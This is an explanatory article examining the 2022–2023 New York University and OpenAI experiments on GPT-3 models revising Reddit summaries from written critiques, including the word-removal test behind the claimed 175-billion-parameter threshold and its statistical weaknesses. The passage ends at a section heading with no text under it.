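# Did only the largest GPT-3 models use critiques to improve summaries? The 2022–2023 experiments and the claimed size threshold

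## Summaries, critiques and the GPT-3 models before April 2022

Refinement from critiques is a technique in which a language model rewrites an earlier output using a written comment on what is wrong with it. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University and at OpenAI, which built the GPT models, tested the technique on summaries. The New York group reported in April 2022 that only models with 175 billion parameters used such comments accurately. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Later readers often took the finding to mean that a model needs at least 100 billion parameters to improve a summary using a critique. But the group had compared model sizes on a different task, which was deleting chosen words from an artificial sentence.

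### Prompts, finetuning and the GPT-3 family

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word across a large dataset, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). During such training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the real next word more probable.

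A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Since the model only continues text, a good prompt makes the wanted answer the likely continuation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sorted prompts by the number of worked examples in them: an instruction alone (zero-shot), one example, or as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Finetuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on examples of one task, usually thousands or more. In the critique experiments, researchers put the post, the summary and the critique into a prompt and asked for a better summary, and the New York group then finetuned a model on the rewritten summaries.

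Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with size, and the benefit of adding examples to the prompt often grew with size too. They illustrated this with a toy problem, removing random symbols from a word, on which the larger models did much better. They called these results "particularly striking" compared with the general trend. This gave some reason, two years before the word-removal test, to suspect that deletion puzzles exaggerate the effect of size.

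OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers send prompts and receive completions. The four main models were Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), the New York group's first paper, put their sizes at roughly 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. It relied on outside estimates because OpenAI did not disclose the sizes. Babbage is about four times the size of Ada and Curie about five times the size of Babbage, but Davinci is about 26 times the size of Curie.

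Each model also came in a version trained to follow instructions. OpenAI researcher Jan Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) why the plain models needed this training. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random webpage would continue. InstructGPT, the instruction-trained model, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

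*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made these models. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers finetuned GPT-3 on those examples. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer, and in a final round of training they optimised the finetuned model to score highly on those predictions. They did this for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

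The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. How well a model responds to a request therefore depends on its training as well as its size, at least for the mix of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. Summarization requests made up only about 4% of the prompts in the ranking data.

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022. The New York group's 2022 paper uses "InstructGPT" for the instruction-trained models it accessed through the API. The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), identifies them as text-davinci-001 and its smaller counterparts and uses the name FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy".

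### How people judged the summaries

The New York experiments took their posts from Reddit, where users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Völske and colleagues collected about three million such posts with their summaries in 2017. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues filtered the collection to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. In a typical one, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date the next day, a half-hour cycle ride to the beach. His summary mentions the date, the beach and his terror, but not the cycling.

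They used Reddit posts instead of news articles, the more common choice at the time. On news articles, their labelers (the people paid to compare summaries) preferred the first three sentences of the article to the summary that came with it, so a model could do well by copying, which worked badly on Reddit posts.

Researchers had long scored summaries automatically, most often with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE is easy to compute, but a good paraphrase can score low and a fluent mistake can score high. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with their labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models finetuned on human-written examples. For the better models, which they had trained on human preferences, agreement fell to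 about 50%, the rate expected by chance. When they selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality stopped rising early and at a low level. Scheurer and colleagues cited this weakness in 2022 as their reason for using human evaluators.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, each labeler wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. Even so, labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a test set, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Much of the apparent noise in later results comes from people disagreeing about short texts.

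Length also affects how people judge summaries, because a longer summary can cover more of the post and people tend to reward coverage. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, their models' advantage over the Reddit authors' summaries shrank by about five percentage points. Critiques often point out a missing detail, so a summary rewritten from a critique is likely to gain some of its advantage from being longer.

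The same study shows that small models can write good summaries when trained for it. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was finetuned only on human-written examples. Any threshold at 175 billion parameters would therefore have to concern acting on a critique in the prompt, rather than writing a decent summary of a Reddit post.

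### Win rates and their margins of error

Both New York papers report their results as win rates. An evaluator reads a post and ranks the summaries that different methods produced for it, with ties allowed. Tied summaries each receive the average of the places they occupy, so a ranking of (1, 2, 2, 4, 5) becomes (1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5). If *n* summaries are tied at rank *r*, each receives (*r* + (*r* + *n* − 1))/2.

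To compare two methods, the researchers give a method one win for each post where its summary ranks higher and half a win for each tie. The win rate is the total divided by the number of posts. A method that wins on 40 posts, ties on 20 and loses on 40 has a win rate of (40 + 10)/100, or 50%. Ties were common because a model told to improve a summary often returned an exact copy. A method that only copied the original would score exactly 50% against it, so 50% indicates no difference.

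A win rate on 100 posts is an estimate, and another 100 posts would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure would typically vary between such samples. For a win rate *p* over *n* posts, it is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or slightly less if there are many ties. With 51 wins in 100 posts, that is √(0.51 × 0.49/100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 41% to 61%, so the true rate could be a clear loss, a clear win or no difference. Four times as many posts would halve the standard error and narrow the interval to about 46% to 56%.

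Papers use "±" differently. Stiennon and colleagues and both New York papers use it for one standard error, so the "51.0 ± 5.0%" that Scheurer and colleagues report in 2022 is the case just worked out. Ouyang and colleagues use it for 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. A comparison of two win rates includes the uncertainty in both. If each has a standard error of 5 points and the samples are separate, the gap must reach about 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. These calculations don't account for a biased evaluator or for test posts that differ from the ones a reader cares about.

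### What a critique adds to a comparison

By 2022 the standard way to teach a model human preferences was to show people two or more outputs and record which they liked better, as Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues had done. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the rejected summary was inaccurate, badly written or merely too short. Stiennon and colleagues had suggested collecting richer signals, including edits and explanations of why a labeler preferred one output.

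Scheurer and colleagues built their 2022 method on this point. One of their examples shows how much information a few sentences of feedback can hold. A woman wonders whether to ask her boyfriend if he lied about visiting an old flame, and the model's summary includes little more than that. The critique calls for removing the word "committed" before "boyfriend" and adding three details: the visit came about four months into the relationship, he had denied it when both were drunk, and he had lied before.

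Critiques take about three times as long to collect as comparisons. In the 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues timed paid annotators, who took on average 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary from scratch. Because writing a critique saved only 13 seconds over writing the summary, critiques are worth collecting only if the model can use them to improve its text. The New York group therefore first tested which models could do so.

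"Using a critique" covers three separate questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

- Does the model do what the critique says? An evaluator can check the new version against the critique point by point. In the old-flame example, the version that the researchers' method selected dropped "committed" and added the denial and the earlier lies. It said the visit came early in the relationship, without the four months.
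- Is the result a better summary? For this, evaluators rank the new version against the original without regard to the critique. A model can follow a critique and still do worse here. The New York group capped summaries at 48 tokens, so a detail that the critique demanded might push out one that mattered more.
- Would the summary have improved without the critique? A model told simply to write a better version may fix the fault unprompted, or improve something that the critique never mentioned.

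Answering the last question requires a control. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, June 2022), an OpenAI study, compared conditional refinement, in which the model receives the original answer and a critique of it, with direct refinement, in which it receives only the answer. The New York group called these "refinement with feedback" and "refinement without feedback". Its two prompts describe a good summary in identical words, but only one includes the critique and an instruction to follow it. When given the old-flame summary without a critique, the model kept "committed" and added that the author was torn about whether to ask.

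If evaluators prefer conditional refinements to the original summaries 60% of the time and direct refinements 55% of the time, the critique accounts for five points of the gain over 50%, and the request to improve accounts for the other five. With 100 posts, chance could easily produce a five-point gap between the two methods.

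## April 2022: the word-removal test behind the 175-billion figure

To find out which models could act on a critique, the New York group gave eight of them the simple task of deleting named insults from a sentence. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, April 2022), a version of the group's first paper, reported the results. Scheurer and colleagues repeated the test for the 2023 paper. Neither paper compares model sizes at refinement in any other way, so the figure of 175 billion parameters comes entirely from this test.

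### How the test worked

The researchers generated the sentences automatically from a fixed list of 25 offensive words. For each sentence, they drew one to ten different words at random and put them after "You are such a". They also included "nice person" in every sentence, so that something sensible remained even when all the insults had to be removed.

The paper's example sentence contains two insults. The prompt opens with "In this text, many toxic and offensive words are used:" followed by the sentence, "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The critique comes next: "The ideal text should remove the word jerk, but otherwise be unchanged: You are". The prompt ends there, and the model has to complete the new sentence. The correct answer is "such a nice person and an idiot."

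The researchers arranged the prompt so that a corrected sentence would be the most likely continuation, without using a direct command. Each critique named one to three insults, but never more than the sentence contained. The papers show only an example with one insult.

The models answered by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so gives the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated. Generation stopped at a line break or after 200 tokens. For the summaries, the researchers instead had the model write several refinements per critique and chose among them.

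A script then compared the answer with a target sentence, which the researchers had also generated automatically, and counted the answer as correct only if the two matched exactly. A model that deleted the right insult but misplaced a comma therefore scored zero, the same as a model that repeated the sentence unchanged.

### The scores

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model matched the target, plus or minus one standard error. The 2022 scores have one decimal place, as in the version titled *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. Scheurer and colleagues rounded them to whole percentages in the other version.

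| Models and year | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3, 2022 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 0.8 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| Plain GPT-3, 2023 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| Instruction-trained, 2022 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 5.4 ± 0.6 | 35.6 ± 1.3 |
| Instruction-trained, 2023 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 1.3 |

Davinci scored about 30 points higher than Curie, the next-best model. The gap is nearly 20 times its standard error, too large to be due to chance.

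Instruction training did not improve results on this test. The instruction-trained Curie scored 3.3 points below the plain Curie in 2022, a gap of more than three standard errors. The instruction-trained Davinci also trailed the plain version by about three points in both years, though a gap of that size could be chance. The researchers do not discuss the pattern. The prompt may have suited the plain models better because it reads like a document to continue, not a customer's request. The instruction-trained models may also have been less likely to write insults, which would have made them fail whenever they left out an insult that the critique had not named and the target kept.

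The 2023 scores differ from the 2022 scores by at most 0.6 points. Greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same prompt, so the small shifts suggest that the researchers drew new sentences or that OpenAI had altered the models. Either way, the rerun makes it unlikely that the result came from an unlucky draw of sentences. But it used the same design, so it would reproduce any flaws in it.

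### How many prompts the scores rest on

Neither paper states the number of prompts, but it can be calculated from their descriptions. The researchers sampled 50 sentences for each number of insults from one to ten, then asked the models to remove one, two or three insults. A sentence with one insult allows only one removal count, a sentence with two allows two, and a sentence with three to ten allows three. That makes 1 + 2 + (8 × 3) = 27 combinations, and 27 × 50 = 1,350 prompts per model.

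The published standard errors support the figure of 1,350 prompts. A score of 38.5% on 1,350 prompts has a standard error of √(0.385 × 0.615/1,350), or 1.3 percentage points, which matches the table. With only 500 prompts, one for each sentence, it would have been 2.2 points. The 2023 scores narrow the range further. Curie's score of 8.2 ± 0.7 implies at least about 1,330 prompts, since with fewer the error would have rounded to 0.8. Babbage's 1.7 ± 0.4 implies at most about 1,400, since with more it would have rounded to 0.3. On 1,350 prompts, plain Davinci matched the target about 520 times, Curie about 117 times in 2022 and Ada 13 or 14 times.

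The 1,350 prompts may carry less information than 1,350 independent ones would. The wording of the appendix suggests that the researchers reused the same 50 sentences of each length for every removal count, which would mean there were only 500 sentences in all. A model that fails to remove one insult from a long sentence will probably also fail to remove two from it. Some of the shortest sentences were also repeats, because each contains one insult from a list of 25 and the researchers drew 50 sentences.

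In the worst case, a model would either succeed on every prompt from a given sentence or fail on every one, and the sample would be equivalent to only 500 independent prompts. Davinci's standard error would then be about 2.2 points and Curie's about 1.3. The gap between the two models would still be around 12 standard errors, so the sample was large enough to compare them.

### What a correct answer required

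When the critique named every insult in the sentence, the target was always "such a nice person." This was the case in three of the 27 combinations (one insult of one, two of two, three of three), or 150 prompts. A program that always wrote those words would have scored 11.1%. All the smaller models scored lower, in both years and with or without instruction training.

This supports the researchers' conclusion from the low scores that only the 175-billion-parameter models used the critique a "non-negligible" share of the time. Curie's 8.7% may not show even a modest ability, because a model could reach it by getting only the easiest prompts right. Davinci could not have reached 38.5% that way. Neither paper breaks the scores down by the number of insults in the sentence or the number to remove, so the published results do not show which prompts Curie solved.

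The low scores are weaker evidence about why the smaller models failed. The average prompt had about six insults, and the critique named about two of them. The model had to copy the other four or so in the right order, along with "nice person" and all the articles and punctuation. A small model might have identified the right words to delete and then miscopied the rest. The smaller GPT-3 models had also done badly on Brown and colleagues' symbol-removal problem, which involved no critique. The researchers did not include a control to separate the two skills, such as having each model copy the sentence without removing anything.

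Only the critique identifies which insults to remove, so a model can't do well across the whole set by guessing. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model used the critique, but low scores could have several causes.

In the printed example, the critique says to remove the word "jerk" and leave the text otherwise unchanged. Removing only that word would leave "such a , and a nice person, and an idiot", so any sensible answer also has to drop a comma, an "and" and an "a". The target drops the comma after "person" as well, which is not necessary. A model that answered "such a nice person, and an idiot." would have followed the critique more closely than the target does, but would have scored zero.

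Both papers print the same target, which could be a slip in the appendix or a result of how the researchers generated the targets. The effect on the scores depends on which it was:

- If the missing comma is only a typing slip, the scores are unaffected.
- If the script left out the comma whenever two items remained, as English usually does, the problem affected another three combinations, or 150 prompts.
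- If the script left out all the commas, a model that kept them could have been right only on the 150 prompts with the answer "such a nice person." It could not have scored above 11.1%.

Under the last possibility, Davinci would have had to drop commas often to reach 38.5%. The researchers released their code with the 2023 paper, so it is possible to check the part that builds the target sentences for errors. Faulty targets would tend to lower every model's score, but a model good at picking up the format might lose less than the others.

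### How far the test resembles revising a summary

The critique in the word-removal test is a literal instruction that lists the words to delete, and everything the model needs for its answer is in the sentence it has just read. Critiques of summaries are less exact. In the old-flame example, the critique was that the summary should mention that the boyfriend had lied before. To act on it, the model had to write a new clause, fit it into a 48-token limit and decide what to cut to make room.

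Most critiques of summaries also ask for information to be added rather than removed. Of the 5,000 critiques that Scheurer and colleagues collected from paid annotators for the 2023 study, 77% concerned coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary includes. Another 16% concerned accuracy and 5% coherence.

Word removal demands precision that summaries do not. The test accepted only one string of characters, but there are many good ways to add a detail to a summary, and an evaluator will accept any of them. So even if Curie can't delete a word when the prompt names it, it might still be able to improve a summary, although that request is vaguer and also takes judgment.

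Davinci's score is a reason to doubt that a model must be able to delete words exactly before it can use critiques to improve summaries. The best model passed the test only 38.5% of the time, yet the researchers went on to use Davinci models to refine summaries. The test alone therefore gives little reason to rule out Curie. Curie may well have done badly on summaries too, but finding out would have taken a separate experiment.

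### The sizes of the models

The outside estimates of model size in the 2022 paper came from EleutherAI, a research collective that builds and tests open language models. It had run Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci through several standard tests and compared the results with the scores that Brown and colleagues published for their eight sizes of GPT-3. One of the tests was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage:

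| API model | HellaSwag score | Closest published GPT-3 | Its HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350 million | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3 billion | 54.7% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175 billion | 78.9% |

The other tests mostly pointed to the same sizes, with some noise. On LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, Curie scored 68.5%, slightly closer to the 2.7-billion-parameter model's 67.1% than to the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 70.3%. EleutherAI warned that the match was not "ironclad evidence". Its versions of the tests differed a little from those in the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI was probably still adjusting the API models.

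The 2023 paper lists Babbage at 1 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion, leaves Curie and Davinci unchanged, and has an unexplained dash in place of Ada's size. *GPT is something really wide*, an undated page on a personal website, gives the same three sizes and notes that OpenAI documented none for Ada. That page is thin evidence, but the change to Babbage's size also suggests that the researchers had replaced the outside estimates with OpenAI's own numbers. The 2023 paper cites an index of models that OpenAI had published for researchers.

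The uncertainty about Ada's and Babbage's sizes hardly affects the finding, because both models scored close to zero. Curie's size matters more, since it marks the lower edge of the jump. But even if Curie were twice as large as estimated, Davinci would still be 13 times as large as Curie.

### The untested range

The researchers tested no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Scores were about 9% at the smaller size and 38.5% at the larger, and the experiment does not show whether performance rose steadily between them or jumped at some point. Later readers attached a figure of 100 billion parameters to the finding, but the researchers tested no model of that size.

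Models inside the range did exist. Brown and colleagues had trained a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 70.9% on HellaSwag, about two and a half points above Curie. It was not among the four main models that OpenAI offered through the API, so the New York group could not simply have added it in 2022. *GPT is something really wide* also lists Cushman, a 12-billion-parameter API model, but OpenAI had built it for writing code, which would have made it an awkward comparison.

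By 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had finetuned OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model released by Meta, to judge whether a summary was good. They chose it partly because it gave them more control over training than the API did. But they used OPT only as a judge, and the 2023 word-removal test covered the same four GPT-3 sizes as before. Testing OPT-13B would also have left most of the range unexplored, because 13 billion parameters is near the bottom.

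### How the researchers used the result

These gaps mattered little for the group's immediate purpose, which was to choose a model for the summarization experiments. The test gave the researchers a reason to choose the largest model, but they did not treat it as a precise ranking. In 2023 they chose the instruction-trained Davinci for refining summaries because of that training, although the plain Davinci had scored about three points higher.

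When reporting the scores, the researchers write only that the largest models incorporated feedback a non-negligible amount of the time. In the introductions and conclusions of both papers, they go further and write that the 175-billion-parameter models do so "accurately", which is generous for models that got fewer than four in ten prompts right.

The researchers go further in a post about the 2023 work, *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research. They describe learning from language feedback as "a capability that only emerges in the largest (175B) GPT-3 models". The sentence doesn't mention offensive words or exact matches, and it appears in a list of findings mostly about summaries and computer code. A reader could easily take it to mean that the group had tried smaller models on summaries and seen them fail, but in both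 studies the researchers had refined summaries only with Davinci.

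## April 2022: refining and training on 100 Reddit summaries

In their first summarization experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had an instruction-trained Davinci model (InstructGPT) write summaries and then rewrite them using critiques. They then finetuned the plain Davinci on the rewritten summaries. The experiment tested whether critiques helped InstructGPT improve its summaries, and whether finetuning on the rewrites helped Davinci write better summaries itself. It included no smaller model, so it can't show an effect of size.

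### From critique to finetuned model

The researchers took 100 posts from the Reddit collection that Stiennon and colleagues had filtered, and InstructGPT wrote one summary of each. Two of the researchers read the posts and summaries and wrote the critiques, with instructions to say how to improve the summary.

InstructGPT then received the post, the summary and the critique, and wrote 20 refinements for each critique. The software drew each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so the 20 versions differed. The 48-token limit cut some off mid-sentence, and the researchers deleted the unfinished sentences.

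To pick one of 20 refinements, the researchers used an OpenAI embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept the refinement with the highest cosine similarity between its list *a* and the critique's list *b*, which is (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). This score equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is lower the further apart they point. The researchers reasoned that a critique, though not itself a summary, often describes what the better text would contain. The method worked here but failed in 2023 on more varied critiques from paid annotators.

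In the last step, the researchers finetuned plain GPT-3 on the 100 chosen refinements, because OpenAI's API did not allow customers to finetune InstructGPT. Each training example contained only a post and its chosen refinement, so the finetuned model never saw a critique. It learned to write in one attempt the kind of summary that InstructGPT wrote in two. Because there were so few examples, the researchers chose the training settings by five-fold cross-validation, training on 80 examples and checking on the other 20, five times, so that each example was used for checking once.

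### One summary from start to finish

The paper includes ten random examples. In one, a woman's boyfriend has invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. InstructGPT's first summary, written in her voice, mentioned the invitation and her unease about implying that she would be their daughter one day. It ended by asking whether this was too soon or she was overthinking it.

The critic called the summary mostly correct but said it should also mention that the relationship was just starting and the couple had not discussed a future together, and that she could not be with her own mother that day, which was one reason for the invitation.

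The refinement that the embedding score selected includes most of the critique's points. In it, the woman feels weird about the visit because the couple "haven't talked about a future together yet" and she can't spend the day with her own mother. That quoted phrase and the summary's opening reference to her as "the original poster" are both copied word for word from the critique. Selecting for similarity to the critique tends to favour such copying.

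The rewrite also dropped her worry about becoming their daughter and her question, which was presumably why she posted. The first summary was already 40 words long, so new details had to replace old ones. Even with the critique, whether the rewrite is better is a matter of taste.

Two other versions show what the selection and the critique each contributed. A refinement that the researchers picked at random from the 20 ended with advice that she get to know the parents, which appears in neither the first summary nor the critique. When InstructGPT had to improve the summary without a critique, it returned the same text with one capital letter and one comma added.

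### Refinements against the originals

Two researchers who had not written critiques ranked five summaries of each post: the original, the selected refinement, a randomly chosen refinement, a direct refinement (written without a critique) and the Reddit author's own. The table gives the other four summaries' win rates against the original. Scheurer and colleagues listed the last three figures in their 2023 paper.

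| Summary | Win rate against the original (%) |
|---|---|
| Selected refinement | 67.0 ± 3.1 |
| Randomly chosen refinement | 60.5 ± 3.0 |
| Direct refinement | 50.3 ± 2.6 |
| Reddit author's summary | 60.8 ± 3.4 |

The randomly chosen refinement beat the direct one by about ten points. This is the fairest measure of the critique's effect, since both are single attempts and only one had a critique. Choosing the best of 20 added 6.5 points, which is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. Against the Reddit authors' summaries, the selected refinements won 54.0 ± 3.5% of the time and the original summaries won 39.3 ± 3.4%.

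One researcher also checked whether each new summary had incorporated the critique. The selected refinements incorporated at least one of its points 72.0 ± 4.5% of the time, compared with 15.0 ± 3.6% for the direct refinements, which InstructGPT wrote without seeing the critique. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so InstructGPT did use the critiques.

This standard was easy to meet, though, because most critiques made several points. In another printed example, a 19-year-old woman is unhappy with a boyfriend who wants nothing serious. The critic asked the model to add that they had been together for seven months, that he was not passionate and did not want sex, that she was frustrated, and that she thought she was in love. The selected refinement added that the two were dating and that she was frustrated, which counts as a success by this measure. The selection rule also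 favoured refinements that echoed the critique, so the 72% is somewhat higher than a single attempt would achieve.

Scheurer and colleagues concluded that the refinements were better because they incorporated the critique. That is likely, but they did not report whether the refinements that incorporated a point from the critique were also the ones judged better. They had both judgements for the same posts, so they could have checked.

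### Two judges on the same posts

The standard errors in the table seem too small for 100 posts. Without ties, a win rate of 67.0% on 100 posts has a standard error of 4.7 points, but the table gives 3.1. Ties reduce the error because each counts as half a win, which is closer to the average than a win or a loss. With ties, the standard error is √((*p*(1 − *p*) − *t*/4)/*n*), where *p* is the win rate, *t* is the share of ties and *n* is the number of posts. To bring 4.7 down to 3.1, half of the comparisons would have to be ties, including half of those between the originals and the Reddit authors' summaries, which are different texts by different writers.

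The Reddit authors' summaries beat the originals 60.8% of the time and lost 39.3% of the time. These figures add up to 100.1%, which can only happen if the true values were 60.75% and 39.25% and both were rounded up. With ties counted as half wins, 60.75% requires 200 judgements or a multiple of 200. Evidently both researchers ranked all 100 posts, and the paper treats their rankings as 200 independent results.

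The two judges' scores are not independent, since a bad summary will tend to look bad to both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, describes the correction as a sliding scale. If two scores always agree, they count as one observation, and if they are unrelated, they count as two. A simple version is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, credits to the statistician Kish. The design effect multiplies the variance by 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of scores per post and *ρ* is the correlation between them, so the factor for two judges is 1 + *ρ*.

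The correlation between these two judges is unknown, but Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement among researchers, which gives a rough estimate. For evenly matched summaries, 73% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46. This would increase the standard errors by a factor of √1.46, or about 1.2. In the worst case, where the judges always agree, the factor would be about 1.4.

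| Comparison | As published | *ρ* = 0.46 | *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected refinement against the original: points above 50% | 17.0 ± 3.1 | 17.0 ± 3.7 | 17.0 ± 4.4 |
| Randomly chosen refinement minus direct refinement | 10.2 ± 4.0 | 10.2 ± 4.8 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |

The first result holds under any correction. The second, which isolates the effect of the critique, drops from about 2.6 standard errors to about 2.1, or 1.8 in the worst case. These figures may be too low, because the calculation treats the two win rates as coming from separate samples. Both rates are based on the same posts and original summaries, and a weak original raises both, so the gap between them varies less than the calculation assumes. The critique probably did help, but the experiment could not establish precisely by how much.

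By the same formula for ties, the standard error of 2.6 points for direct refinement, in which InstructGPT revised the summary without a critique, implies that about 46% of the 200 judgements were ties. This fits the researchers' remark that the model often returned an exact copy. In the remaining cases, the refined summary was about as likely to be worse than the original as better.

### Weak originals and strong ones

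Scheurer and colleagues also broke down the results by the original summary's rank among the five. When the original ranked fourth, refinements with a critique beat it 83 ± 3.9% of the time, compared with 49 ± 5.4% for direct refinements. When it ranked second, direct refinements did better, beating it 31 ± 5.8% of the time, compared with 8 ± 4.0% for refinements with a critique. They found this intuitive, since a bad summary leaves more room for improvement.

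The groups were small. The percentages are consistent with about 50 judgements for the originals ranked fourth and 32 for those ranked second, since 2.5 wins out of 32 is 7.8% and 10 out of 32 is 31.25%.

A larger problem is that the researchers grouped the posts using the same rankings from which they calculated the win rates. A summary ranked fourth out of five has lost to three of its four rivals, so their average win rate against it is 75%. For a summary ranked second, the average is 25%. The average is (*r* − 1)/4 for an original at rank *r*, whatever the critiques contain. (If the researchers rounded half-ranks such as 3.5 when they formed the groups, the averages shift a little.) Refinements were therefore bound to do well against low-ranked originals and badly against high-ranked ones.

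That explains why the win rate rises as the original's rank gets worse, but not why it rises by 75 points with a critique and by only 18 without one. Copying probably explains much of the difference. Suppose that critiques were useless, so that a refinement with a critique was just another summary of the same average quality, and that direct refinement always returned the original unchanged. The copy would tie with the original and have a win rate of 50% at every rank. The refinement with a critique would beat every original ranked last and lose to every one ranked first, with win rates of a third and two thirds at the ranks in between. A graph would show the same crossing pattern, and critiques would appear to help weak summaries and harm strong ones.

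The real figures fall between that extreme and a fair comparison. Based on the group sizes above, about four in ten direct refinements in each group tied with the original, which moves their win rate towards 50% in both. Critiques may well help weak summaries more, as the researchers thought, but this analysis would give much the same result if they didn't. A sound test would require grading the originals before anyone had seen the rewrites, then sorting by that grade.

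### The finetuned model

For the headline result, the researchers tested the finetuned model on 100 new posts. One of them ranked all the summaries alone. The win rates are against the Reddit authors' summaries:

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 19.0 ± 3.9 |
| InstructGPT | 35.0 ± 4.8 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on InstructGPT's original summaries | 44.0 ± 5.0 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on the selected refinements | 51.0 ± 5.0 |

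Scheurer and colleagues describe the last figure as roughly human-level summarization from 100 critiques. But finetuning on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries, without critiques, raised GPT-3 from 19% to 44% (third row). The critiques therefore account for at most seven of the 32 points gained, and some of those seven came from selecting among 20 refinements.

In the direct comparison, the model finetuned on refinements beat the one finetuned on originals 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time. That is 1.4 standard errors above an even split. If the two models were equally good, the one finetuned on refinements would do at least this well about one time in ten. The researchers would have needed about 400 posts to detect a true 57% win rate four times out of five. They called the findings initial and planned larger evaluations. When they trained on 100 refinements again in 2023, the advantage did not reappear.

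Relying on one evaluator is a separate problem, because more posts would not correct for one person's taste or hopes. The evaluator belonged to the team that designed the method, and the paper does not mention hiding which model wrote which summary. Hiding the source would have helped less in the earlier ranking of refinements, where an exact copy reveals direct refinement and a phrase like "the original poster" can reveal the use of a critique. In its 2023 paper, the group itself listed author-written critiques and author evaluations among the possible reasons why the 2022 experiment had given a different result.

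"Human-level" also depends on which humans. When the group later paid people to write careful summaries, evaluators preferred those to the Reddit authors' own 72.0 ± 3.2% of the time. A model that matches the Reddit authors is therefore still well short of careful human writers.

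## June 2022: OpenAI compares five models on summaries

In June 2022, two months after the New York group's first paper, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI made a comparison that the group had not made, by having models of different scale refine real summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports that the more capable models could improve a summary by critiquing it and then rewriting it, while the less capable models gained nothing. This is the best early evidence that scale matters for refining summaries, but it can't support a figure of 100 billion parameters because the researchers ranked their models by training loss rather than parameter count. Each model also worked from its own critiques, so the weaker models had weaker critiques to work from.

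The study mainly tested whether model-written critiques could help people judge texts that are hard to check unaided, and refinement was a small part of it. Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than labelers who saw none. Saunders and colleagues then tried refinement as a further check that the critiques were useful. They cite the New York group's preprint and thank Scheurer and Campos for discussions.

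### Topic-based summaries and the training data

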